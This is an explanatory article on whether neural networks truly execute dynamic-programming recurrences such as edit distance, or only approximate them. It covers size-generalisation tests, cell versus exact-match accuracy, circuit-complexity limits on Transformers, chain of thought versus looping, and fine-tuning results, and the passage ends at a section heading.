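# Can neural networks learn to execute dynamic-programming algorithms? What exact-match results show

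## Dynamic programming and what it means for a network to execute it

Dynamic programming is a method for solving a problem by solving smaller problems of the same kind. Spelling correctors, parsers and route planners use it. A program solves each smaller problem once, stores the answer in a table, and looks it up whenever a larger problem needs it. One short rule, the recurrence, computes every entry from entries already filled, and the rule is the same whatever the table's size.

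Training adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, without anyone specifying the rule. A network trained on the inputs and outputs of a dynamic program might compute the recurrence, or it might compute another function that agrees with the recurrence on inputs like those in training but differs elsewhere. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes the difference in terms of size. Breadth-first search, which explores a map outwards from a starting point, finds every reachable town whether the map has ten towns or ten thousand, while a network fitted on small maps usually loses accuracy as the maps grow.

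### Subproblems, table and recurrence

Richard Bellman named dynamic programming and made it popular in the 1950s, while he worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. "Programming" had the older sense of planning or scheduling, as the chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Jeff Erickson's algorithms textbook explains. The idea is much older than the name. In the seventh century, the Indian scholar Virahāṅka counted the poetic meters that fill a line of n beats, where a light syllable lasts one beat and a heavy one lasts two. Every line ends in a light or a heavy syllable, so the count obeys M(n) = M(n−1) + M(n−2), and with M(0) = M(1) = 1 it runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. A recursive program that applies this rule directly solves the same small cases repeatedly, and its running time grows exponentially. If it stores each count the first time, it needs only about n additions. Erickson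 calls dynamic programming "recursion without repetition" and warns that students focus on the table of stored results because tables are familiar, when the hard part is finding a correct recurrence.

Edit distance, for example, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i letters of the source string and the first j letters of the target. Each D(i, j) is a subproblem and fills one cell of the table. The cells along the top and left edges are the base cases. Turning i letters into an empty string takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and turning an empty string into j letters takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j.

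For every other cell, look at the last operation in a cheapest list of edits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use this table to measure how closely a language model reproduces memorised text, and they spell out the cases. The last operation deletes a source letter, inserts a target letter, or pairs the two last letters, and in each case the rest of the list solves a smaller subproblem. That gives the recurrence:

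D(i, j) = min { above + 1, left + 1, diagonal + c }

"Above" is the value in D(i−1, j), "left" is the value in D(i, j−1), and "diagonal" is the value in D(i−1, j−1), while c is 0 if the two letters are equal and 1 if they differ. The rule can reuse old answers because every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. If there were a shorter route to some intermediate string, using it would shorten the whole path, so the original path would not have been the shortest. The chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* in Jurafsky and Martin's language-processing textbook gives this argument.

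Here is the full table for turning "ab" into "acb".

| | (empty) | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **b** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D(1, 2) is the fewest edits that turn "a" into "ac". The cell above it holds 2, the cell to the left holds 0 and the diagonal cell holds 1. The letters a and c differ, so the candidates are 2 + 1, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, and the smallest is 1. For the last cell, D(2, 3), the cell above holds 2, and the left and diagonal cells each hold 1. Both letters are b, so the diagonal step adds 0. The candidates are 2 + 1, 1 + 1 and 1 + 0, so the edit distance is 1.

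A program can fill the table in any order that computes each cell after the three neighbours it depends on. It can go row by row, column by column, or along the diagonals that run from lower left to upper right, since cells on the same diagonal do not depend on one another. To recover the edits, the program also stores in each cell a pointer to the neighbour that supplied the minimum, then follows the pointers back from the last cell, a step called the traceback. In the example, the traceback goes diagonally from D(2, 3) to D(1, 2) because b matches b, then left to D(1, 1), which corresponds to inserting c, then diagonally to D(0, 0) because a matches a.

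### The networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as setting negative values to zero. A plain stack of such layers is called a multi-layer perceptron. During training, a program compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In answers-only training, the examples contain only inputs and final answers. Researchers can also supply hints, which are intermediate states of the algorithm, as extra targets.

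A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens (letters, words, numbers) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a score s for every candidate position, turns the scores into weights by dividing each e^s by the sum of all such terms, and fetches the weighted average of the candidates' contents. A small multi-layer perceptron then processes each position separately. If each position stood for one cell of the edit-distance table, attention would have to fetch the three neighbouring cells and the two letters, and the perceptron would have to compute the minimum. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, so a twelve-layer Transformer performs twelve rounds of attention whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. If the network fills the table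 directly, two 64-letter strings require it to compute 127 diagonals one after another. To get more rounds, a language model can write out intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, and read them back as input, while a looped network applies one block with the same weights repeatedly.

A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. In each round, every node computes a new vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours. All nodes use the same small function, so the network can run on a graph of any size. The design resembles Bellman–Ford, a dynamic program for shortest routes, in which each node repeatedly adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest sum. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, argue that a graph network therefore only has to learn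 that one update, a sum and a minimum, while a multi-layer perceptron would have to learn the entire loop. However, the architecture only ensures that the nodes share a function, and training might not produce the Bellman–Ford update.

### Executing and approximating

A network executes a recurrence if it computes the cells by a mechanism equivalent to the recurrence, applied in the same way to every cell and at every input size. A network that fills the table by diagonals or stores the cells in an unfamiliar numerical code still executes the recurrence. A network approximates the recurrence's output if its answers agree with the table over some range of inputs, however it computes them. One way to do this is with a shortcut, a learned function that gives right answers on the training distribution without following the algorithm, but fails elsewhere.

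A network can sometimes get edit distance right just by comparing the lengths of the strings. Strings whose lengths differ by k are at least k edits apart, a bound that Cooper and colleagues use to skip cells. If a researcher makes training pairs by taking random strings and inserting a few letters into each, the distance always equals the difference in length, and a network that only compares lengths scores 100% on new pairs made the same way. That network correctly outputs 1 for "ab" and "acb", but it also outputs 0 for "ab" and "ba", which are 2 edits apart.

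The most common way to tell the two apart is to test size generalisation, meaning performance on larger inputs than any in training. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used a task simpler than edit distance but similar in kind. Five entities each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network must output who holds what at the end. A fixed rule computes each state from the one before. An ordinary seven-layer Transformer and a looped one were trained on 2 to 10 swaps, from final states only, and both were right on every new example in that range. On 11 to 19 swaps, the ordinary network got the whole final state right in 28.1% of cases and the looped one in 90.6%. On 20 to 40 swaps, the looped network fell to 4.6%. Neither network therefore executes the rule at every size, which tests within the training range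 alone would not have revealed.

Success on larger inputs is weaker evidence than failure. The length-comparing network would pass a test on strings of a thousand letters if the tester again made the pairs by insertion. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes actual looped Transformers that generalise to longer inputs without recovering the intended intermediate states, particularly where the task permits a shortcut that discards information.

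Testing on unusual inputs can expose failures that testing on larger inputs does not. The recurrence also works on strings of one repeated letter, on pairs with no letter in common, and, if the input states the costs, on costs outside the usual range. For example, raising the substitution cost from 1 to 2 changes only one constant in the recurrence, but it raises the distance between "intention" and "execution" from 5 to 8. For graph algorithms, the equivalent test uses a different kind of graph. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) trained graph networks to carry out breadth-first search on random graphs of at most 16 nodes. One of the networks labelled 99.2% of nodes correctly on random graphs of 1,600 nodes, but only 55.6% on planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing edges) of the same size. Planar graphs of that size also have longer paths, so the drop reflects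 both the different structure and the extra rounds of search, neither of which a test on random graphs alone would have revealed.

Another test is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the output. If the network fills in the table, a probe, which is a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations, should be able to recover the cell values. But a probe that predicts cell values well on average could be reading differences between prefix lengths instead. For "ab" and "acb", a table made from length differences alone has the rows 0 1 2 3, 1 0 1 2 and 2 1 0 1. It matches the true table in 11 of 12 cells, including the final answer, and differs only at D(2, 2), where "ab" and "ac" have equal length but are one edit apart. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing the probe on cells where the edit distance and the length difference are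 not equal.

A value that can be read from a network's internal state may still play no part in producing the answer. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing the value and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose an experimenter overwrites D(1, 2) with 5. The diagonal step into the last cell adds nothing, so it now gives 5, while the step from the left gives 2, and the output should rise from 1 to 2. Overwriting D(1, 3) with 5 should leave the output at 1, because the minimum did not come from that cell. The length-comparing network would output 1 both times, so only the first change shows that it is not executing the algorithm.

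None of these tests covers every size, but a proof can. Mohsenvand gives finite checks on the weights of one kind of trained attention layer which, under stated conditions, establish that its answers are correct at all sizes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves, for a class of Transformers, that exact agreement with a target on all strings up to some length implies agreement at every length. Even so, a network can be correct at every size without executing a given recurrence. For example, a network that computed Virahāṅka's counts by repeatedly squaring a two-by-two matrix would be correct for every n, but it would use only about log n multiplications and skip most of the counts in between.

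### Cell accuracy and exact match

Cell accuracy is the share of individual output entries that are correct. Exact match is the share of inputs for which every output entry is correct. The usual terms are node accuracy and graph accuracy in papers on graphs, and token accuracy and sequence accuracy in papers on sequences.

If each of N cells were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the exact-match rate would be p^N. With 99% cell accuracy on 100 cells, that is 0.99^100, or 37%. The table for two 64-letter strings has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells besides the base cases, so 99.9% cell accuracy would give an exact-match rate of about 2%. Getting 99% of such tables entirely right would require no more than about one wrong cell in 400,000.

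If cell errors are not independent, the same cell accuracy can produce very different exact-match scores. For tables of 100 cells, a cell accuracy of 99% can mean an exact match of 0%, if every table has one wrong cell, or 99%, if one table in a hundred is wrong in every cell. Minder and colleagues' results on their larger graphs were near the bottom of this range, with node accuracy for breadth-first search close to perfect but a mistake in almost every graph. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports both measures for Transformers whose restricted design lets researchers extract the learned computation as Python code. Four of its nine tasks show how the gap between the two measures varies.

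| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram (counting) | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Dyck 2 (matching brackets) | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

Of the top two tasks, the bracket task has higher token accuracy but lower sequence accuracy. Dividing the token error rate by the sequence error rate gives a rough explanation. In the counting task, a wrong sequence had well over half its tokens wrong, so the errors were concentrated in a few sequences. In the bracket task, a wrong sequence had about 15% of its tokens wrong, so the same number of errors made more sequences wrong. The gap between token and sequence accuracy is clearest in addition, where three in four digits were correct but almost no complete sums were.

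Errors cluster partly because each cell is computed from earlier ones. Suppose a network computing the "ab" to "acb" table misses the match between the two a's, writes 1 into D(1, 1) instead of 0, and then applies the recurrence correctly. All six computed cells will be one too high. The minimum can also discard an error, as it does when D(1, 3) is too large, so how far an error spreads depends on which cell it occurs in. In the looped networks of *Beyond the Training Horizon*, local errors persisted and accumulated at extreme lengths because the learned updates did little to correct them.

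Errors also share causes. A network that misreads one pair of letters will tend to misread it wherever it occurs, and a test set mixes easy inputs with hard ones. The ordinary Transformer of Jung and colleagues got 53.9% of individual positions right on inputs with 11 to 19 swaps. If the five positions were independent, exact match would be 4.5%, but it was 28.1%. On the inputs it didn't get entirely right, the network placed only about 36% of the balls correctly, where guessing would place 20%. Swaps also make errors dependent, since a missed swap typically leaves two entities with the wrong ball.

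Treating node errors as independent is sometimes a fair approximation. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) estimated graph accuracy for a standard graph network by raising node accuracy to the power of the number of nodes, and came within 3 percentage points of the measured value on each problem. The estimate can be only slightly wrong when node accuracy is very low, or so high that errors are rare even across a whole graph. Between these extremes, only a direct measurement of exact match is reliable. This matters more on large inputs, because *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) reports that the gap between node and graph accuracy widens as graphs grow.

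The same paper raises a difficulty with scoring problems that have several right answers. Two strings have only one correct edit-distance table, but it may allow more than one traceback. For example, "a" can be turned into "aa" by inserting the new letter first or second. If the output marks inserted letters with a 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both right and (1, 1) is wrong. But each entry of (1, 1) matches one of the right answers, so a score that credits each entry for agreeing with any right answer gives it 100%. Exact match against a single stored answer can instead reject a right answer, such as (0, 1) when the stored answer is (1, 0). For outputs like these, the tester has to check whether the answer as a whole solves the problem.

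## Theorems on which networks can express a dynamic program

A network can execute a recurrence only if some setting of its weights computes it. Expressivity theorems establish, without any training, whether such weights exist for a network of a given depth, width and number of steps. For a dynamic program, most of the results depend on the number of cells and the length of the longest chain in which each cell is computed from the one before. For the edit-distance table of two 64-letter strings, these are 4,096 and 127.

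### Algorithmic alignment

Xu and colleagues based their argument about graph networks and Bellman–Ford on a general form that covers many dynamic programs:

Answer[k][i] = DP-Update( Answer[k−1][1], …, Answer[k−1][n] )

Answer[k][i] is the answer to subproblem i after k rounds, and DP-Update is the recurrence. One round of a graph network, known as a message-passing step, has the same shape:

h_i[k] = Σ_j MLP( h_i[k−1], h_j[k−1] )

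The vector h_i[k], which node i holds after round k, corresponds to Answer[k][i]. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the vectors of nodes i and j, and the network sums the results over j. Bellman–Ford takes a minimum instead of a sum, so the MLPs must both add edge lengths and approximate the minimum, for instance by taking exponentials before the sum and a logarithm after it. Edit distance fits this form with one node per cell. Every cell recomputes its value in each round and reaches its final value at most one round after its three neighbours do, so the network needs one round per diagonal.

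This match does not make graph networks more expressive than multi-layer perceptrons. Xu and colleagues proved that a graph network can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of a bounded number of objects, and that a multi-layer perceptron can represent any function a graph network can. They therefore looked for a difference in sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a network needs before its output is within ε of the right answer on all but a fraction δ of new inputs from the same distribution.

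Their definition of algorithmic alignment treats a network as n modules, which in a graph network are its perceptrons. The network aligns with a target function g, with value M, if two conditions hold. First, there are functions f_1, …, f_n such that the network computes g when each f_i replaces module i. Second, n · max C(f_i) is at most M, where C(f_i) is the number of examples module i needs to learn f_i. M is small when no module has to learn a hard function. A single large perceptron has n = 1, but its one module has to learn the whole algorithm, which makes C large.

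Xu and colleagues then proved that a network whose alignment with g has value M can learn g from M examples, with ε and δ larger only by constant factors. For the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the resulting bound on the number of examples is about ℓ² times larger for a perceptron than for a graph network. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that the perceptron needs more examples. The theorem also assumes that the trainer fits the modules one after another and gives each the right intermediate results as labels, which amounts to supplying hints. It covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so it does not apply to size generalisation.

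Xu and colleagues trained networks without such labels on a game whose solution is a shortest path with unknown travel costs. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the test accuracy of a four-round graph network by 23%. The same change raised accuracy by only 0.2% for a network that processes objects separately and sums the results. Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds on these inputs, but graph networks reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven, so high accuracy did not depend on running the textbook algorithm round by round. Xu and colleagues explain the four-round result by a faster version of Bellman–Ford that this network also matches.

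### From one example to a general template

Xu and colleagues used Bellman–Ford as an example but did not prove the correspondence in general. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) set out to make it precise in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*. This was difficult because neural networks multiply and add real numbers, while shortest-path programs add and take minimums, and need a value ∞ for nodes that no path has reached yet. But the two systems obey similar laws. For example, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c, and likewise a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). Algebraists call any such system a semiring.

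Dudzik and Veličković wrote a template for one step of computation that leaves the choice of semiring open. It first copies each input to every place that needs it, then combines the copies at each place into a message, and finally pools the messages that arrive at each output. For Bellman–Ford, the template copies each node's distance d_v onto its outgoing edges, adds the edge length w, and takes the minimum at the receiving node. Each node also sends itself its current distance plus zero. The result is exactly Bellman–Ford's update:

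d_u ← min { d_u, min over v of (d_v + w_vu) }

With vectors of real numbers, and a perceptron applied to each message, the same template gives a standard message-passing network.

The template also explains why one design does not suit every dynamic program. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest route between every pair of nodes by checking whether a detour through a third node would be shorter. It computes a distance for each pair, but each check involves three nodes. A standard graph network sends one message per pair, so Dudzik and Veličković proposed one that sends a message per triple. For 100 nodes, it sends a million messages instead of 10,000. In all these cases, the network needs the graph of subproblems in advance. The template specifies where values go and how the network pools them, but the perceptrons still have to learn the arithmetic.

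### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Transformers that answer without intermediate steps have a limit on what they can compute, whatever their weights. Theorists prove this by translating the network into a circuit, an arrangement of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also its running time if gates work in parallel.

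The theorems usually assume log precision, meaning that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to specify any position in the input, but too few to encode the whole input in one number. Threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, can add n such numbers in a few levels, regardless of n. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute a Transformer layer or a fixed stack of layers. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with fixed depth and polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for Transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0.

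A larger class, NC1, contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates solve in depth proportional to log n. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NC1 are outside TC0. On that assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that there is a context-free language for which every fixed-depth Transformer of polynomial width misclassifies some string. A context-free language is a set of strings that a grammar's rewriting rules can generate. The result means that no such Transformer can correctly execute the CYK algorithm on every string for that language. CYK is the standard dynamic program for deciding whether a string belongs to a context-free language, and it fills a table that records which grammar symbols can generate which stretches of the string.

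The hard case in their proof is a finite automaton, which is simpler than most grammars. It reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Barrington showed in the 1980s that, for some automata, deciding whether the automaton accepts a string is as hard as any problem in NC1. Jung and colleagues' ball-swapping task is of this kind, because every swap is a permutation of five objects and the final state is the product of the swaps. Five is the smallest number of objects for which Barrington's proof works. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) uses products of this type as a test problem.

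If the assumption holds, no weights would make Jung and colleagues' seven-layer Transformer correct for every number of swaps. But the theorem does not give the length at which errors must begin, so it does not explain why the trained network already failed on 11 to 19 swaps. It also concerns correctness on every string, so a network that fails on one string in a million counts as wrong, even though it would have near-perfect exact match on a random test set. The theorem limits only networks of polynomial size. As Feng and colleagues point out, one layer with n attention heads could gather a whole input of length n into the last position, where a large enough perceptron could approximate any continuous function of it.

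Deciding whether a grammar generates a string is even harder when the grammar is part of the input. The problem is then P-complete, so a very shallow circuit for it would yield one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The status of edit distance is less clear. Feng and colleagues did not prove such a limit for it, and Xu and Sato place it in TC1, which allows threshold circuits whose depth is proportional to log n.

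A network with a fixed number of layers can solve some problems whose dynamic program is a long chain of cells. One example is the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Its recurrence is P(i) = P(i−1) + x_i, modulo 2, so every cell depends on the one before. But a threshold circuit can count all the 1s at once, so parity is in TC0. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites constructions of Transformers that compute parity without writing any intermediate steps.

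### Writing out the cells

Chain of thought removes the depth limit, because the number of operations in sequence grows with the length of the text. Feng and colleagues proved that this is enough for dynamic programs of the form

dp(i) = f( n, i, s[g(n, i)], dp[h(n, i)] )

Here i names a cell, n lists the lengths of the inputs, g selects the input tokens that the cell needs, h selects the earlier cells it needs, and f computes the new value. Each cell must use at most a fixed number of tokens and earlier cells. In edit distance, each cell uses two letters and three neighbouring cells. A final step takes the answer from a single cell, or from the minimum, maximum or sum of several.

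Some familiar recurrences need rewriting to fit the theorem. The length of the longest increasing subsequence ending at position i is normally one more than the best length at any earlier position with a smaller number, so a cell may depend on every earlier cell. Feng and colleagues instead used a table dp(j, k), which stores the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends at position j and whose second-last element is at position k or earlier. Each cell depends on only two others, dp(j, k−1) and dp(k, k−1), but for 100 numbers the table has 5,050 cells instead of 100. In their experiments, the networks wrote out the shorter array, which this theorem does not cover.

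The theorem also assumes that the number of cells and all the values grow at most polynomially with the input length. Perceptrons of constant size must approximate f, g and h, find the next cell in the order, identify which cells count towards the answer, and compute the final output. A smaller error may require larger weights, but only polynomially larger, and small errors in the perceptrons' inputs must not grow out of control. Edit distance meets these conditions because its update consists of additions, a minimum and a test of whether two letters are equal. Grammar membership also meets them, with an extra layer to look up which symbols a rule contains.

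The network in the proof has four blocks of layers. Suppose it is filling the table for "ab" and "acb" row by row and has just written D(1, 1) = 0.

1. The first block locates the separators between the strings, calculates the lengths 2 and 3, and finds the name of the next cell, (1, 2).
2. The second block works out what this cell needs: the values of (0, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first letter of the source and the second letter of the target.
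3. The third block uses five attention heads to fetch these items, which are 2, 0, 1, a and c. A perceptron then computes min { 2 + 1, 0 + 1, 1 + 1 } = 1.
4. The fourth block writes the name (1, 2) and the value 1. When the table is complete, it instead collects the final answer from the cells that count towards it.

An attention head finds the right cell by comparing each cell's name with the target name. The score is highest when the names match and falls as the difference between them grows. The second block also computes squares because attention can calculate the squared difference as a sum of products, (x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y².

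The same number of layers, heads and vector entries is enough for every n. Log precision is enough too, because cell names, positions and values grow at most polynomially. Two 64-letter strings have 4,225 cells including the base cases, so 13 bits can number them, and 7 bits can hold any distance between the strings. But the weights may change with n, so the theorem only guarantees a network that is right on all inputs up to a chosen maximum length. Executing a recurrence requires one set of weights that is right at every size.

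The construction also simplifies how a language model generates output. The network outputs each cell's name and value together as one vector, and a rounding step moves that vector to the nearest valid pair before it becomes the next input. This removes small errors at each step, so they don't accumulate. An ordinary language model chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it might need several tokens for each cell.

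Writing every cell is slow, but there are limits to how much shorter a chain can be. Amiri and colleagues studied Transformers with hard attention, where each head reads exactly one position. They proved that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, it is possible to fix some input positions so that the output no longer depends on the rest, which still make up a constant share of the input. Parity changes whenever any bit changes, so it needs a chain at least proportional to the input length. They also proved linear lower bounds for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one node of a graph can reach another.

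### Looping compared with chain of thought

A looped Transformer updates all positions together in each loop. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reviews constructions in which looped networks run breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

Other theorems about looping concern approximation rather than algorithms. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that a looped Transformer of fixed size can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a fixed length, provided that the function treats positions symmetrically and the weights have unlimited precision. The proof divides the possible inputs into small cubes and uses the loops to go through a list of stored outputs, one for each case, which is closer to a lookup table than to a recurrence. For ten tokens with one number each, halving the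 width of the cubes requires about 4,000 times as many loops. Sharing weights between loops also adds an error that depends on how much neighbouring entries in the list differ. Xu and Sato remove it by letting the block's scaling depend on the loop number, so the loops no longer perform identical operations.

A more useful description of an algorithm is a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are operations, and its arrows run from each result to the operations that use it, without forming a cycle. A dynamic-programming table is such a graph, with one node per cell. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) proved that chain of thought can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, writing the nodes one at a time. They also proved that a looped Transformer can evaluate it in a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth, because it computes all nodes at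 the same depth together.

The looped result needs more assumptions, because looping does not lengthen the sequence and so adds no memory. The number of values the network must hold at once can grow at most linearly with the input length, and the graph can have at most as many outputs as the input has tokens. Edit distance satisfies both conditions if the only output is the distance, but outputting the full table would exceed the limit on outputs. A network that fills in the table diagonal by diagonal needs to keep only the last two diagonals, which together hold about as many values as there are letters in the two strings.

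In their 2026 paper, Xu and Sato drop these two assumptions by adding blank positions to the input and letting the network grow.

| | Chain of thought | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed for a graph | proportional to the number of nodes | proportional to the depth |
| Edit distance for two 64-letter strings | 4,096 cells | 127 diagonals |
| Bound on parameters in the 2026 construction | proportional to those for one node's function | the same, multiplied by the number of nodes |
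| Problems solvable in about log n steps | inside TC0 | exactly TC1 |

The third row matters for whether a network executes a recurrence. The chain-of-thought construction uses the same weights for every node, while the bound for looping allows a separate copy of the function at each node, even though all the cells of a dynamic program follow the same rule. Both constructions also allow a different network for each input size.

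The last row follows from a counting argument. If a network writes only 0s and 1s, there are n possible chains of log₂ n steps, and a shallow circuit can check them all at once, so such short chains cannot compute anything outside TC0. This argument does not apply to loops, which pass on whole vectors at every position, and log n loops give exactly TC1. If TC1 is larger than TC0, log n loops can therefore compute strictly more than log n chain-of-thought steps, and Xu and Sato proved the same kind of separation for higher powers of log n. A loop does more arithmetic than a chain-of-thought step because it recomputes every position, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time in practice because loops make better use of parallel hardware.

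Since edit distance is in TC1, a looped network could compute it in about log n loops, far fewer than the number of diagonals. One way is to treat a list of edits as a path from the table's top-left cell to its bottom-right cell. For two 64-letter strings, the path has at most 128 steps. A program can find the shortest paths of at most one step between all pairs of cells, join them into paths of at most two steps, then four, and reach 128 after seven doublings. In this simple form, the program has to store nearly 18 million distances, most of which are not in the original table. Like computing Virahāṅka's counts by squaring matrices, this method gives the right answer at every size without executing the recurrence.

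A network that samples its chain of thought at random can run randomised algorithms, such as those that estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato proved that, under a standard assumption about randomised counting, looping without randomness cannot match this for some problems. A dynamic program is deterministic, so it gains nothing from this randomness.

The two methods can be combined. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed networks that run L loops for each token they write. These networks simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and write 1/L as many tokens as the same simulation without loops. This result is more uniform than that of Feng and colleagues because the learned weights do not change with the input size or with L. However, the positional encoding and the number of loops do depend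 on the input size, and the proof assumes that the network's memory already holds the input in the right arrangement.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

In all these constructions, a person chooses the weights, and training by gradient descent may never find them. Transformers can express parity, for example, but Amiri and colleagues report that ordinary training fails on long inputs. They cite an explanation by Hahn and Rofin based on sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer. For parity, this equals the length of the input. A Transformer can represent such a sensitive function only at a very sharp minimum of the training error, where a small change in the weights makes the error much larger, and gradient descent rarely settles there. If the network writes out the parity so far after each bit, every step depends on only two bits and the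 minimum becomes much less sharp.

To test how much of the chain Transformers need in training, Amiri and colleagues kept only every k-th intermediate parity for strings of up to 500 bits. The networks succeeded across these lengths only when k was at most about 3. A longer gap leaves more bits for the network to combine without guidance. Zhou and Lu conjecture that their own construction would face a similar difficulty, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on the steps between written tokens, but they did not test this.

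The theorems also do not determine which of several expressible functions a network will learn. A Transformer that can fill the edit-distance table can also use the length-difference shortcut, which is much simpler and fits insertion-only training pairs just as well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers what networks can express and leaves generalisation open.

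## Transformers trained or prompted on dynamic-programming tasks

Even if weights that execute a recurrence exist, training may never find them, so the next evidence comes from trained networks. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed study, tested the large language models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and one dynamic program. It concluded that Transformers piece together patterns from training instead of learning a procedure. Later experiments with small Transformers complicate that conclusion, because the results depend heavily on how the network writes or repeats its steps.

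### The best sum of non-adjacent numbers

The dynamic program takes a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 and chooses the numbers with the largest possible sum, with no two adjacent in the list. The answer marks each chosen number with a 1 and the rest with a 2. If several choices tie, only the answer that comes first in dictionary order counts, so every list has a single right answer.

Let a_i be the i-th number and dp_i the best sum available from position i to the end. The best choice either skips a_i, which leaves dp_{i+1}, or takes it, which rules out the next number and gives a_i + dp_{i+2}. Choosing nothing gives 0. The recurrence is therefore

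dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0)

A program fills the cells from right to left and treats cells past the end as 0. Here is the table for the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2].

| Position | Number | Skip it | Take it | dp_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 + 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 + 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 + 5 | 8 |

A pass from left to right then recovers the chosen numbers. It takes a number if doing so achieves dp_i and it did not take the previous one. Here it takes the 3, skips the 2, skips the 1 because 1 + 2 is less than 5, takes the 5 and skips the last 2. The answer is 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, with a sum of 8.

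Dziri and colleagues first prompted GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3, LLaMA and FlanT5 without further training. When the prompt contained only the problem, accuracy fell towards zero as the lists grew, and LLaMA and FlanT5 were near zero at every length. Adding five examples with answers but no steps helped very little. Five examples with a scratchpad containing every dp value and choice raised GPT-4's accuracy at most lengths, but accuracy still declined on longer lists.

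A prompt that contains only the problem tests whether the model can both find the recurrence and execute it. The scratchpad examples supply the recurrence, so they come closer to testing execution alone. Benchmarks such as DP-Bench test whether a model can turn a problem into a dynamic program. A language model with a code interpreter could write the recurrence above in a few lines of Python and get lists of any length right without its own network computing a single cell. Only answers that a model works out in text, without tools, are therefore evidence about execution. The scores of Dziri and colleagues are for such answers, but they date from January to May 2023 and do not describe current models.

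The fine-tuning experiments give a cleaner test because the training data are known exactly. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 142,000 of the 177,155 possible lists of up to five numbers and kept the rest for validation and testing. They trained one version on answers only and another on scratchpads. Both were close to perfect on new lists of up to five numbers. On lists of six to ten numbers, the answers-only version's accuracy dropped sharply, and the scratchpad version also failed.

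The near-perfect score within the training range is weak evidence that the model executes the algorithm. Each five-number list differs in just one number from 50 others, about 40 of which were in the training set. The scratchpads overlapped even more, because the cells dp_2 to dp_5 depend only on the last four numbers. Ten other lists share those four numbers, and about eight of them were in the training set, so for nearly every test list the training data already contained the whole table except dp_1, the last cell computed.

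### Pattern matching and accumulating errors

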